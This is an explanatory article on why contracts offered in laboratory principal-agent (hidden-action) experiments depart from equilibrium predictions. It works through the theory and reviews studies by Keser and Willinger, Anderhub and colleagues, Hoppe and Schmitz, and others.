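# Why contracts in principal-agent experiments differ from equilibrium predictions

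## What does standard theory predict when effort is hidden?

In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, for work that affects the principal's income. Shareholders rely on a manager, a landowner relies on a sharecropper, and an insurance company relies on its policyholders to lock their doors. Much of the difficulty in designing their contracts comes from differences in what the two sides know. Under hidden action, also called moral hazard, the agent chooses how hard to work after signing and the principal never sees the choice, so pay can depend only on the result. Under hidden information, or adverse selection, the agent knows something relevant before signing, such as the cost of the work, that the principal does not. The textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) distinguishes the two by whether the parties sign before or after one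 of them knows something the other doesn't.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) credits the hidden-action model to Bengt Holmström (1979) and to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1983). The model is hard to test on the records of real firms because hidden effort doesn't appear in them, as *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2018) points out. Experimental economists therefore test it in the laboratory, where participants play for money and the experimenter sees every choice. For more than thirty years, many of the contracts offered in these experiments have paid the agent more, and exposed the agent to less risk, than the model predicts. The size of this gap depends on the prediction, which can be worked out in full for a small example.

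### The game and its solution

Claudia Keser and Marc Willinger first reported a simple laboratory version of the game in *Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden* (2000). The principal offers the agent a contract with two payments, one for each possible result. If the agent rejects it, both earn nothing. If the agent accepts, the agent then chooses low or high effort. With the low-cost parameters, low effort costs the agent 13 points and gives the principal an equal chance of gaining 50 or 100 points. High effort costs 20 points and raises the chance of gaining 100 to 80%. The principal sees the gain but not the effort, and pays what the contract specifies.

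Write *a* for the payment after a gain of 50 and *b* for the payment after a gain of 100. The agent can then expect:

- from low effort, 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* − 13
- from high effort, 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* − 20

The equilibrium prediction comes from working backwards, so the agent's last decision is the place to start. Having accepted, the agent chooses high effort if it pays at least as well on average as low effort:

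0.2*a* + 0.8*b* − 20 ≥ 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* − 13

This is the incentive constraint, and it simplifies to *b* − *a* ≥ 23.33. High effort costs 7 points more than low effort and raises the chance of the larger payment by 30 percentage points, so the larger payment has to exceed the smaller one by at least 7 ÷ 0.3 points.

One step earlier the agent decides whether to sign at all. Rejection pays zero, so a contract meant to buy high effort must satisfy the participation constraint:

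0.2*a* + 0.8*b* − 20 ≥ 0

In words, average pay must cover the cost of the work.

Grossman and Hart's method for finding the principal's best offer, which Rasmusen sets out in three steps, is to find the contracts that induce each level of effort, pick the cheapest for each level, and compare profits. For high effort, the participation constraint requires an average payment of at least 20. Paying 0 after the low gain and 25 after the high one averages exactly 20 (0.8 × 25), and the difference of 25 exceeds the 23.33 that the incentive constraint requires. The principal's average gain under high effort is 90, which leaves 70 after the payment. For low effort, a flat wage of 13 is enough, and the average gain of 75 leaves the principal 62. High effort is worth 8 points more to the principal, so the theory predicts that the principal offers (0, 25), the agent accepts, and the agent works hard.

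A few similar contracts do equally well in theory. For example, (1, 24.75) also costs 20 points on average and satisfies the incentive constraint. If payments must be whole points and cannot be negative, only (0, 25) remains. It leaves the agent indifferent between signing and refusing, and theory usually assumes that an indifferent agent signs. A principal who does not want to rely on this assumption can offer (1, 25), which raises both the agent's expected payoff and the principal's expected cost by 0.2 points.

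Comparing (0, 25) with some other contracts shows how the two constraints work.

| Payment after a gain of 50 / 100 | Agent expects from low effort | Agent expects from high effort | Selfish agent chooses | Principal expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 / 13 | 0 | −7 | low | 62 |
| 20 / 20 | 7 | 0 | low | 55 |
| 0 / 25 | −0.5 | 0 | high | 70 |
| 10 / 35 | 9.5 | 10 | high | 60 |
| 20 / 44 | 19 | 19.2 | high | 50.8 |

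Net surplus, the expected return from the work minus the cost of effort, is 70 under high effort, and under (0, 25) the principal takes all of it. The agent earns zero on average, gaining 25 − 20 = 5 points four times out of five and otherwise losing 20, while the principal ends with 75 or 50. To get high effort without exposing the agent to any loss, the principal must pay at least 20 after the low gain and 43.33 after the high gain, which leaves the principal a little over 51 points on average instead of 70. A selfish principal who had ruled out losses for the agent would earn more by giving up on high effort and paying the flat 13.

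The agent ends up with zero because the principal has the right to make the only offer, not because effort is hidden. If the principal could see effort and write it into the contract, a flat payment of 20 for high effort would produce the same payoffs, 70 for the principal and 0 for the agent. When effort is hidden, a flat 20 no longer induces high effort, so the principal has to make the agent's pay depend on the result, which shifts risk to the agent. Hoppe and Schmitz study a similar game in which a player can turn down an offer and make another, and they assume equal bargaining power to predict its outcome. There, too, the agent's pay must rise with the result (by at least 4.8 points on their numbers), but the predicted contract gives each side 10 of the 20 points available.

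### The assumptions behind the prediction

The prediction of (0, 25) rests on the assumptions that both players care only about their own points, calculate correctly, correctly anticipate how the other will act, and value a gamble at its average payoff.

The standard prediction assumes, among other things, that both parties are selfish. An agent who resents a split of 70 to 0 can reject the contract without lowering their expected payoff, depriving the principal of 70 points. A principal who expects this will offer more, and so will one who dislikes taking everything. An agent who receives a generous flat wage may also work hard in return, even though low effort would earn them more.

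Under the equilibrium contract, (0, 25), the agent loses only half a point by choosing low effort and nothing by rejecting, so a small miscalculation can reverse either decision. Rejection hurts the principal far more, because the principal still expects 62.5 points from an agent who signs and chooses low effort but gets nothing from one who rejects. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents reject (0, 25), only one in ten rejects (10, 35), and everyone who signs works hard. The principal then expects 35 points from the equilibrium contract and 54 from the more generous one, so even a selfish principal would do better to offer (10, 35).

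Even if every agent were selfish and made no mistakes, a principal who doubted this would have reason to pay more. Economists call such doubt strategic uncertainty. Hoppe and Schmitz, for example, describe a principal who is unsure whether the agent has understood that high effort is in the agent's own interest.

An agent who minds the one-in-five chance of losing 20 points will want either higher average pay or a smaller gap between the two payments, and a smaller gap weakens the incentive to work.

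All four failures can push the principal towards a more generous contract, so a generous offer alone is not enough to identify the cause. Separating the explanations requires other evidence, such as which contracts agents refuse, how hard they work after signing, and whether behaviour changes with practice.

Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by attention, calculation and experience, so people do not always find or choose their best option. Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 for a proposal he had made in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He wanted to replace the "economic man" of theory, who knows every option, foresees every consequence and can solve any optimisation problem, with a decision-maker who has the information and computing power that people have. Simon (2008) names the same two limits, knowledge and computational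 capacity, in *Rationality, bounded*. His best-known alternative to maximising is satisficing, which means going through the options until one is good enough. A principal who may offer anything from 0 to 50 points after the low gain and from 0 to 100 after the high gain has 5,151 contracts in whole points to choose from. A satisficing principal who wanted about 50 points of profit and a contract under which the agent never loses points could stop at (20, 44) without working out that (0, 25) could be expected to earn 70.

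The other idea is social preferences, which means that a player cares about the other player's payoff or intentions as well as their own payoff. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of three decades of research, separates theories about how payoffs are distributed from theories about kindness and guilt. Inequity aversion is a distributional theory in which a player dislikes earning less than the other and, usually less strongly, earning more. Reciprocity, which means rewarding kind treatment and punishing unkind treatment at a cost to oneself, belongs with the theories about kindness. The review finds that a large majority of people have some form of social preferences and only a minority are purely selfish. If so, the assumption of selfishness is wrong for most participants in these experiments, though that does not show how much it matters for contracts.

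### A contract offer as an ultimatum

The clearest evidence that the assumption of selfishness fails in situations like this one comes from a simpler game, the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze first took to the laboratory in 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer offers the smallest amount possible. The responder could threaten to refuse anything less than half, but once a low offer is made, carrying out the threat only costs the responder money. Working backwards therefore rules out such threats. Rasmusen's chapter also rules them out in the contract game, since otherwise the agent might commit to rejecting every contract that did not hand over all the gains.

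Fehr and Charness report that responders in societies around the world reject uneven offers, that proposers often anticipate this, and that responders receive roughly 40% of the money on average.

A take-it-or-leave-it contract has the same structure. The principal proposes a division of the net surplus, and the agent either accepts it or rejects it and destroys the surplus. Under (0, 25), the proposed division is 70 to 0, about as lopsided as an ultimatum can be. Agents in contract experiments do reject lopsided terms. In Cabrales and Charness (2008), principals chose one of three menus of contracts for a team of two agents whose types they did not know, and there were numerous rejections of the more lopsided menus. This game involved hidden information, so it supports the comparison but does not directly test the hidden-action version.

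The comparison with the ultimatum game has limits. A responder in that game can easily see which choice pays more, so Fehr and Charness treat systematic rejections as a sign of social preferences rather than confusion. The agent in the contract game has to weigh two payments, two costs and two sets of odds to work out what an offer is worth. An agent who rejects (0, 25) may be angry at the split, may have miscalculated, or may not want a one-in-five chance of losing 20 points. The agent can also retaliate by signing and then choosing low effort, which costs the agent half a point and the principal 7.5, whereas an ultimatum responder can only accept or reject.

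According to Rasmusen, letting only the principal make an offer is a simple way to represent many agents competing for one principal. It need not distort the result, because the modeller can raise the value of the agent's alternative to whatever level competition among principals would produce. When a player's income does not alter the trade-off between money and effort, bargaining power has no effect on which effort level is efficient. But an experimenter who pairs one principal with one agent leaves out the competition, which changes how people respond to unfair offers. Fehr and Charness describe ultimatum experiments with several responders, in which proposers offer much less, rejections fall dramatically and the proposer keeps most of the money. The standard prediction may therefore describe a crowded labour market better than two strangers in a laboratory, even if the strangers and the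 job seekers have identical preferences.

### How a laboratory runs the game

Hoppe and Schmitz randomly assigned 754 University of Cologne students to be principals or agents and paired them anonymously through a computer network. Everyone read instructions and had to answer comprehension questions before starting. The wording was neutral, in the hope that participants would respond to the payoffs and not to ideas about bosses and workers. The players were called "A" and "B", high effort was "rolling a die", and low effort was "not rolling a die". Participants earned points, which the experimenters converted into euros. A session took 45 to 60 minutes and paid 13.44 euros on average, including 5 euros for turning up.

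In most such experiments, effort is a number with a cost attached, which the agent picks on a screen. A random draw with stated odds then determines the result, and the principal sees only that result. The result has to be random because if high effort always produced 100 and low effort always 50, the principal could infer the effort. Experimenters can hardly collect money from participants, so if an agent can lose 20 points, a starting balance or income from other rounds has to cover the loss.

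Experimenters must also choose how often people play, and with whom. In a one-shot session, participants play once and know it. They can't hope for future benefit or reputation, so any remaining cooperation is easier to attribute to social preferences. They also get no practice, which is a drawback if the question is whether people who understand the game behave as predicted. Practice can matter a good deal. Erlei and Schenk-Mathes (2017) ran six versions of a hidden-action experiment for *Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships* and found clear differences between the versions in the early periods but hardly any by the end.

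Repeating the game with the same partner gives participants practice but also lets them form a relationship. If players are selfish, make no mistakes and know which round is the last, that relationship should have almost no effect on play. Nobody has a reason to be generous in the final round, so nobody has a reason to be generous in the round before it, and so on back to the first. In *An Experimental Study of a Dynamic Principal-Agent Relationship* (1996), however, Güth, Klose and colleagues observed that trust and reciprocity developed between partners over several periods, but did not carry over to the next game with a new partner.

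Random rematching, in which the computer forms new anonymous pairs every round, is the usual compromise. It lets people learn the game without building up a history with a particular partner. In a small group, though, the same two people may unknowingly meet again, and participants who have met influence one another's later choices, so a session of thirty people does not yield thirty independent observations. A stricter rule that never pairs the same two people twice prevents repeat meetings, but Hoppe and Schmitz note that it leaves room for very few rounds if the experimenter also wants a reasonable number of independent observations.

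## What contracts do people offer in the laboratory?

In Keser and Willinger's 2000 experiment, participants played the game worked through above, where theory predicts that the principal offers (0, 25). Agents tended to choose the effort level with the higher expected payoff, as the theory assumes. Principals departed from the theory in two ways. Many of their contracts failed the incentive constraint, so a selfish agent would sign and then choose low effort. Principals also paid enough that the agent would not make a loss after either result.

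The equilibrium contract always includes that loss. The two payments must differ to induce high effort, and they must average 20 to leave the agent nothing beyond the cost of the work. One payment must be below 20, so the agent loses points after the low gain. A risk-averse agent needs average pay above 20 to sign, but the smaller payment is still below 20. If it covered the cost, the principal could cut both payments equally and the agent would still sign. A principal who refuses to impose a loss therefore has to overpay or give up the incentive for high effort.

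### Three rules for a fair offer

Keser and Willinger found that the contracts followed three rules:

- The agent's pay is at least as high after the better result as after the worse one.
- The agent never risks a loss.
- The agent's net profit is no higher than the principal's.

The contracts that satisfy all three rules make up the fair-offer area. With the low-cost numbers and high effort, the rules become *b* ≥ *a*, *a* ≥ 20 and 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* ≤ 55, where 55 is the 20-point cost of high effort plus half of the 70-point net surplus. On a graph of the two payments, the area is a triangle with corners at (20, 20), (20, 63.75) and (55, 55). The table below gives the principal's share under high effort.

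| Payment after a gain of 50 / 100 | Better result pays at least as much | Agent never loses | Principal's share of net surplus | In the fair-offer area | Selfish agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 25 | yes | no | 100% | no | high |
| 20 / 20 | yes | yes | 100% | yes | low |
| 20 / 44 | yes | yes | 73% | yes | high |
| 24 / 45 | yes | yes | 70% | yes | low |
| 30 / 65 | yes | yes | 46% | no | high |
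| 45 / 30 | no | yes | 81% | no | low |

"Fair" describes this area only loosely, because the third rule limits how much the agent can get but sets no minimum. A flat payment of 20 therefore qualifies, even though it leaves a hard-working agent with nothing.

The rules also don't account for incentives. Of the 5,151 possible contracts in whole points, 794 lie in the fair-offer area, and only 176 of those give a selfish agent a reason to work hard. A principal who picked a fair contract at random would satisfy the incentive constraint about 22% of the time.

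### A test at four levels of cost

Keser and Willinger derived the fair-offer rules from contracts they had already collected, and rules fitted to one set of data can fail on another. They therefore ran new sessions in France and Germany with four levels of effort cost. They first reported the results in a 2002 working paper, *Theories of Behavior in Principal-Agent Relationships with Hidden Action*, and published the study in a journal in 2007. Changing the cost is a useful test because the rules require the smaller payment to cover the cost, whereas the standard theory requires only that average pay does.

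Principals made 1,620 offers, two of which matched an equilibrium contract. About 40% met both the participation and incentive constraints. Random choice within the fair-offer area would produce a much lower rate in the low-cost game, so many principals probably gave some thought to incentives.

In the low-cost treatment, the average offer was about 24 points after the low gain and 45 after the high gain, where theory predicts 0 and 25. The agent gets about 20 to 24 points more than predicted, whatever the result. The difference between the payments is 21 points instead of the predicted 25, just short of the 23.33 needed to make high effort worthwhile. An agent who accepts this offer can expect 21.5 points from low effort and 20.8 from high effort.

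If the agent works hard anyway, the agent receives about 30% of the net surplus, compared with the roughly 40% that responders receive on average in the ultimatum game. But the agent also receives insurance against a bad draw, which an ultimatum responder doesn't need. The average contract of (24, 45) combines contracts with strong incentives and contracts with almost none, so no single principal may have offered exactly those terms.

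### Scoring a theory by what it rules out

Counting how many offers a theory captures is not enough to compare theories, because a theory that allowed every contract would capture every offer. Keser and Willinger used a measure of predictive success from Reinhard Selten, a German game theorist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics. It subtracts the share of all possible contracts that the theory allows from the share of observed offers that it captures:

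predictive success = share of offers captured − share of possible contracts allowed

A theory that allows every possible contract captures every offer, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0. A theory that allows 15% of the possible contracts also scores 0 if it captures 15% of the offers, because it would capture the same share if principals chose at random. A theory that allows almost no contracts but captures every offer scores close to 1, the best possible score. A negative score means that principals chose the contracts the theory allows less often than they would have at random.

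Subtracting the share of contracts a theory allows from the share of offers it captures has an advantage over dividing one share by the other. Suppose one theory allowed a single contract out of 5,151 and captured two of 1,620 offers, while another allowed 15% of the contracts and captured 95% of the offers. Division would give both a score of about six, meaning that each captured about six times as many offers as chance would produce. Subtraction would give the first 0.001 and the second 0.80, which better reflects how much of the behaviour each describes.

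The score depends on which contracts count as possible. If principals could also offer many absurd contracts, such as paying the agent the whole gain after every result, the fair-offer area would be a smaller share of the total, and the theory would score higher even though it described no more of the offers people made. Comparing two theories over the same set of contracts removes part of this problem.

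The fair-offer rules scored 0.82 when costs were low, and their score fell to 0.49 as costs rose. A score of 0.82 means that the rules captured at least 82% of the offers. On the whole-point grid above, the rules allow about 15% of the contracts, so the highest possible score would be 0.85, and a score of 0.82 would require capturing about 97% of the offers.

Keser and Willinger allowed for a risk-averse agent when they tested the standard theory. A more risk-averse agent needs higher average pay to sign, so the theory then predicts a range of contracts instead of almost a single point, which gives it a better chance of matching the contracts offered. Even so, it scored only 0.05 when costs were low, rising to 0.26 as they increased. The low score at low costs is understandable, because the agent risks a loss in every contract that the theory predicts for high effort, and most principals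 avoided such contracts when costs were low.

### Why the rules fit less well when work costs more

One reason Keser and Willinger propose for the trend is that principals insist on a minimum profit. When costs are low, the surplus is large enough to give the principal that profit and still cover the agent's costs whatever the result. When costs are high, the principal may have to choose between earning that profit and always covering the agent's costs.

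With the low-cost numbers, a principal who wants high effort and insists on an average profit of 40 points can offer the fair contract (20, 44), which leaves the principal 50.8. If, for illustration, both effort costs rose by 20 points, to 33 for low effort and 40 for high effort, the incentive constraint would not change, because high effort would still cost 7 points more than low effort. But to induce high effort without exposing the agent to any loss, the principal would have to pay at least 40 after the low gain and 63.33 after the high one, which would leave an average profit of 31.33. To earn 40, the principal would have to cut both payments by almost 9 points, to about (31, 55). The agent would still expect to come out about 10 points ahead by working hard, but would lose about 9 after the low gain.

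That contract is outside the fair-offer area and looks more like the contracts that standard theory predicts for a cautious agent, who needs extra pay to bear risk. A principal who still wants 40 points would therefore count as evidence for the fair-offer rules at one cost level and possibly for standard theory at another. If the score for the fair-offer rules falls and the score for standard theory rises, principals have not necessarily begun to reason more like the theory's selfish player.

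The area is also smaller at the higher costs in this illustration, where only 282 of the 5,151 contracts satisfy all three rules, or about 5% instead of 15%. This raises the highest possible score to 0.95 but makes the area easier to miss for a principal who only roughly follows the rules. In the high-cost example, a principal who offers 5 points too little after the low gain falls outside the area at (35, 63). The same shortfall would put a low-cost principal at (15, 43).

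The fair-offer rules describe the offers without explaining why principals make them. A principal may protect the agent from losses out of sympathy, or because she expects an agent who faces a loss to refuse. A principal who cannot solve the game may also add a little to the cost of the work because that feels like a reasonable wage. All of these principals could offer (24, 45), and the rules would fit each offer. The rules also do not specify how much principals would pay if, for instance, several agents competed for the job.

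### What agents did with the offers

The agents in Keser and Willinger's 2000 experiment tended to choose the effort that maximised their expected profit, so the principal's profit depended on whether the contract met the incentive constraint. A selfish agent who accepts (24, 45) chooses low effort, and the principal expects 40.5 points. If the principal had paid 3 points less after the low gain, the contract (21, 45) would have given the agent a reason to work hard and raised the principal's expected profit to 49.8. The agent would have lost only 1.3 points on average. By this calculation, the average principal in the low-cost treatment of the later experiment was too generous and also paid part of the money after the low gain, which weakened the agent's incentive to work hard.

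The calculation changes if agents repay generosity. Under (24, 45), high effort lowers the agent's expected profit by only 0.7 points. An agent who feels well treated might easily accept that loss, and the principal would then expect 49.2 points, almost as much as from (21, 45). A principal could therefore reasonably offer (24, 45) by counting on a little goodwill, but could also offer it because they had overlooked the incentive constraint.

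The offers also limit what we can learn from the agents' decisions. Only two of the 1,620 offers matched an equilibrium contract, so almost no agent had the chance to accept or refuse one. Even if agents accept most fair offers, that does not show whether they would have rejected (0, 25). A principal would need to know this to judge whether generosity was profitable.

### A wage and a share of the return

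Principals came closer to the theory in *Efficient contracting and fair play in a simple principal-agent experiment* (Anderhub, Gächter and Königstein 1999, journal version 2002), where they instead offered contracts that combined a fixed wage with a share of the return. The fixed wage could be negative, in which case the agent in effect paid a fee for the job.

Most principals' offers aimed at a fair division of the surplus, whereas the theory predicts that the principal takes all of it. Many of the contracts met the incentive constraint. Agents rejected contracts they considered unfair. Most of those who accepted a contract chose the effort that was best for them under its terms, but effort also depended to some extent on reciprocity, so generous treatment could move it away from the selfish optimum.

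To see why this format may help principals, it is useful to rewrite Keser and Willinger's contracts as a fixed wage *f* plus a share *s* of the gain:

*a* = *f* + 50*s* and *b* = *f* + 100*s*

The two payments differ by 50*s*, where *s* is the agent's share, so the incentive constraint requires a share of at least 46.7%. The fixed wage doesn't affect this constraint because the agent receives it whatever the result. Under the equilibrium contract (0, 25), the agent gets half of the gain and pays a fee of 25 points. Under the average offer of (24, 45), the agent gets 42% of the gain and a fixed wage of 3 points.

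In this form, the share provides the incentive and the fixed wage divides the surplus. A principal who finds the equilibrium contract too harsh can keep the half share and cut the fee from 25 points to 5, which produces the contract (20, 45). This contract protects the agent from any loss, gives the agent 20 of the 70 points, and still makes high effort the better choice. A principal who has to name a payment for each result can offer the same contract, but has to notice that raising only the smaller payment weakens the incentive.

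This may be why Anderhub and colleagues found results closer to the theory, but the two experiments differed in more than the form of the contract, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. The fee would have let their principals take the whole surplus while keeping the incentive intact, yet most still aimed for a fair division. The two experiments therefore had similar results on how the surplus is shared, and differed mainly in whether principals got the incentive right.

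In the 2002 version, Anderhub, Gächter and Königstein described these return-sharing incentives as "reciprocity-compatible", unlike other incentive devices. Agents who received a share of the return could act in their own interest and reciprocate the principal's generosity at the same time, whereas an incentive such as a fine can seem distrustful and discourage voluntary effort.

Principals also seem to like sharing the return when they can choose. Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) let principals choose among a revenue-sharing contract, a trust contract that relies on a fixed wage and the agent's goodwill, and a bonus contract that lets the principal reward the agent afterwards. Most chose revenue sharing. The fixed wage in that contract could not be negative, so principals could not charge the agent a fee. Karakostas and colleagues point out that revenue sharing assumes that the parties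 can observe and verify effort and revenue. A principal who can verify effort could also write the required effort into the contract. The result is therefore evidence about which form of pay principals prefer, but only indirect evidence about how they deal with hidden action.

Anderhub and colleagues conclude that contract design has to respect an equity constraint, which contract theory had neglected. The participation constraint requires that the agent expect to gain from signing, and an equity constraint would also require that gain to be a large enough share of the surplus. Suppose agents in the low-cost game refused any contract that gave them less than 30% of the 70-point surplus. Average pay would have to rise from 20 to 41, and a selfish principal could offer (21, 46), which meets the incentive constraint and leaves the principal 49 points.

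An equity constraint of this kind is consistent with contracts that are both generous and incentive compatible, as many were in the experiment with a wage and a share. It does not explain why so many of Keser and Willinger's principals offered contracts that violated the incentive constraint, because a principal who has to give the agent 21 points still earns more if the contract rewards high effort.

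## When does the standard prediction hold?

Almost none of the offers in Keser and Willinger's later experiment matched an equilibrium contract. Counting matches tests the exact prediction that principals will offer such a contract. Standard theory also predicts the direction in which behavior will change when the experimenter changes the rules. For example, it predicts that agents with hidden effort will work less if their pay can no longer depend on the result.

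A theory can predict the direction of an effect correctly but get the exact contract wrong. Even an offer of (0, 26) contradicts an exact prediction of (0, 25). Directional predictions are easier to get right, and rival theories often make the same ones. Agents who care about both fairness and money will also work less without incentives, so a correct directional prediction shows that people respond to incentives but not that they are selfish.

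### Eight versions of one game

Hoppe and Schmitz designed their experiment mainly to test directional predictions. High effort cost the agent 4 points and gave the principal a five-in-six chance of gaining 26 points instead of 14. Low effort cost nothing and always produced 14. If a pair signed no contract, each player received 5 points. The pair's expected combined payoff was therefore 20 points under high effort, 14 under low effort, and 10 without a contract.

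The 377 pairs each played once, in one of eight treatments that combined three variations:

- Effort was either hidden or verifiable. If it was verifiable, the contract could specify it.
- The result was either contractible, so that pay could depend on it, or known only to the principal, so that the contract could contain only a flat payment.
- The players either negotiated in silence or could write free messages to each other before and during the negotiation.

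The principal made the first offer. The agent could accept it, end the negotiation or make a counteroffer, and the principal could respond to a counteroffer in the same three ways. Each extra round cut the value of every point by 1%. Neither side could gain much by holding out, so theory predicts a nearly equal split.

If effort is verifiable, the theory predicts that the pair will write high effort into the contract. If effort is hidden but the result is contractible, a large enough reward for the better result also produces high effort. If effort is hidden and pay is flat, the agent saves 4 points by choosing low effort at any wage, so the pair should settle on a wage of 7 and low effort. Messages should make no difference, because they do not change the payoffs.

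| Can pay depend on the result? | Messages allowed? | High effort when effort was hidden | High effort when effort was verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 61% | 81% |
| yes | yes | 81% | 87% |
| no | no | 6% | 70% |
| no | yes | 40% | 65% |

In all eight treatments, the theory correctly predicts which effort level was more common. It also correctly predicts that result-based pay matters much more when effort is hidden. Without messages, removing result-based pay cut the share of pairs with high effort from 61% to 6% when effort was hidden, but only from 81% to 70% when it was verifiable. The percentages are shares of all pairs, including the few that failed to agree.

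Hoppe and Schmitz also compared the expected surplus in twelve pairs of treatments. The theory predicts a difference in four of these comparisons, and all four differences appeared in the predicted direction. It predicts no difference in the other eight, but four of them showed one. The theory's errors were therefore all missed effects, since messages and the principal's exposure to risk mattered when it predicted they would not. The four correct predictions of no difference are weaker support than they look, because with about 47 pairs of participants per treatment the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

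The exact prediction did less well. Among contracts in whole points, only (4, 16) and (9, 15) split the expected surplus equally and satisfy the incentive constraint. When effort was hidden and the players could not write messages, 43 pairs signed a contract, and four of them chose (9, 15). The most common contract was (7, 15), chosen by nine pairs. It narrowly misses an equal split, giving the principal 10.3 points and the agent 9.7 on average.

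Of the 43 contracts, 32 met the incentive constraint. That is more than chance would predict, although over half of the contracts allowed by the rules (143 of 253) meet it. The agents' choices support the theory more strongly. Agents chose high effort under 27 of the 32 contracts that met the constraint and low effort under 10 of the 11 that did not.

### Why messages helped

When pay could depend on the result and effort was hidden, messages raised the share of high effort from 61% to 81%. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute this to a fall in strategic uncertainty. Unlike a contract that specifies effort, one that only rewards good results requires the principal to rely on the agent seeing that high effort is more profitable.

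Under (9, 15), the agent expects 10 points from high effort and 9 from low effort. If the agent overlooks this small advantage and chooses low effort, the principal gets 5 points, no more than without a contract. Under (7, 15), the advantage of high effort is 2.7 points, and the principal still gets 7 if the agent chooses low effort. A principal who doubts that the agent will choose high effort should therefore prefer (7, 15), and the contracts fit this pattern. Only 9% of the pairs that signed a contract without being able to write messages chose (9, 15), compared with 32% of those that could write messages and about 60% of those that wrote high effort into the contract. In one exchange, the agent asked for 9 points after the low gain, and the principal objected that this would leave little reason to work hard. They settled on (7, 15), and the agent chose high effort.

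The content of the messages supports the same conclusion. Two students who did not know the study's purpose classified the conversations. They found explanations of the game in 75% of the conversations that led to high effort and 6% of the others. In 49% of the conversations that led to high effort and none of the others, they found a player pointing out that high effort was in the agent's own interest, although they often disagreed about this category.

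Several other mechanisms could produce the same result. For example, messages may have taught players how to write a good contract. Of the 46 silent pairs, 18 did not end in high effort. Three of these signed nothing, ten signed a contract that gave the agent no reason to work hard, and in the other five the agent chose low effort despite having a reason to work hard. So in 13 of the 18 pairs, the problem arose before the agent chose an effort level. A principal might sign a contract without incentives because they doubt the agent, but they might also have overlooked the incentive constraint, and an explanation from the agent would correct that mistake.

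Friendliness may also explain the high effort, since people may work harder for a partner they like. The students rated 75% of the conversations that led to high effort as friendly, compared with 28% of the others. But the conversations don't show what caused the high effort, because players who already understood the game were probably more likely both to explain it and to choose high effort. Replacing the partner with a computer, as Hoppe and Schmitz did in other contract experiments, is a more direct way to test whether doubts about the partner matter.

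The evidence that messages narrow the gap between hidden and verifiable effort also has a statistical weakness. Hoppe and Schmitz found a significant gap without messages and no significant gap with them. The gap shrank from 20 to 6 percentage points, but by a rough calculation this change of about 14 points has a standard error of 12. Messages may therefore have helped about as much when effort was verifiable as when it was hidden. Hoppe and Schmitz use the same comparison to reject risk aversion as the cause of the gap, because messages should not change anyone's attitude to risk, so that argument is no stronger than the comparison.

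Strategic uncertainty cannot explain the effect of messages when pay was flat, because the agent then has no selfish reason to work hard that anyone could point out in a message. Without messages, 9 of the 40 pairs that signed a contract agreed on a wage of at least 10 points, compared with 25 of 47 with messages. At those wages, 3 of 9 agents worked hard without messages, compared with 19 of 25 with them. Agents had promised high effort in about two-thirds of the conversations that led to it and in almost none of the others. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that agents feel guilty about breaking a promise, as Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had proposed after an experiment with a fixed wage. Reciprocity alone should have produced high wages and high effort without messages too.

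### Choosing from a short list

Hoppe and Schmitz's players could choose any payments that protected both sides from losses. In some earlier experiments, including those in *Moral hazard and risk sharing* (Berg and colleagues, 1992) and *Testing Principal-Agent Theory* (Epstein, 1992), principals only had to pick a contract from a short list. Flannery and Roberts (2018) report in *The Use of Non-monotonic Contracts in a Single Period Game* that principals and agents in these two experiments very often did what the equilibrium predicts, but they regard the short list as a limitation.

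*Hidden Information, Bargaining Power, and Efficiency* (Cabrales, Charness and Villeval, 2009) describes this evidence differently, listing the study by Berg and colleagues among those in which contracts are usually more generous than theory predicts. Both descriptions can be right only if the generous offers were rare or close to the optimum, so the 1992 result is uncertain support for the exact prediction.

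Giving principals only a few contracts to choose from does not guarantee that they pick the optimal one either. In Lukas (2007), principals chose between two contracts and generally picked the optimal one, even though it was non-monotonic, paying the agent less for the best result than for a middling one. Brosig, Lukas and Riechmann (2010) used a similar setting with more rounds, and Flannery and Roberts report that principals chose the worse contract almost half the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

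Nieken and Schmitz (2012), in *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory*, used a list of eight contracts, which shows more clearly what principals got right and wrong. Their 179 pairs of students played a game in which the agent worked for two periods. In each period, high effort cost the agent 20 points and guaranteed a success worth 70 points to the principal, while low effort cost nothing and succeeded half the time. Four contracts paid the agent after each success. The other four, which economists call contracts with memory, paid only if both periods were successful, so the agent's incentives in the second period depended on the outcome of the first.

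An agent who earns a payment for each success will work hard only if half of the payment covers the cost of 20, which requires 40 points per success. The principal then keeps 140 − 80 = 60. With a single payment *w* for two successes, the agent's last decision is again the place to start:

- After a failure in the first period, the agent can no longer earn *w* and chooses low effort.
- After a success, high effort makes the payment certain instead of a coin toss, which is worth 20 points whenever *w* is at least 40.
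- In the first period, high effort leads to *w* − 40, while low effort gives the agent a one-in-two chance of reaching *w* − 20. High effort is at least as good if *w* is at least 60.

The principal can therefore pay 60 instead of 80 and keep 80 points. One payment provides incentives in both periods because an agent who fails early cannot earn anything later.

| Contract | Principal's profit in theory | Principal's average profit | Share of principals |
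|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per success | 45 | 51.0 | 8% |
| 30 per success | 40 | 56.7 | 7% |
| 35 per success | 35 | 37.2 | 9% |
| 40 per success | 60 | 46.2 | 7% |
| 50 for two successes | 62.5 | 65.6 | 20% |
| 60 for two successes | 80 | 71.8 | 12% |
| 70 for two successes | 70 | 68.3 | 22% |
| 80 for two successes | 60 | 56.4 | 14% |

The directional predictions generally held. Sixty-nine percent of principals chose a contract with memory, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Agents also responded to the incentives. With a payment of 60, fourteen of the eighteen agents who succeeded in the first period worked hard in the second, and none of the four who failed did. The best contract in theory also earned the most in practice, but only 12% of principals chose it, about what random choice among eight contracts would produce.

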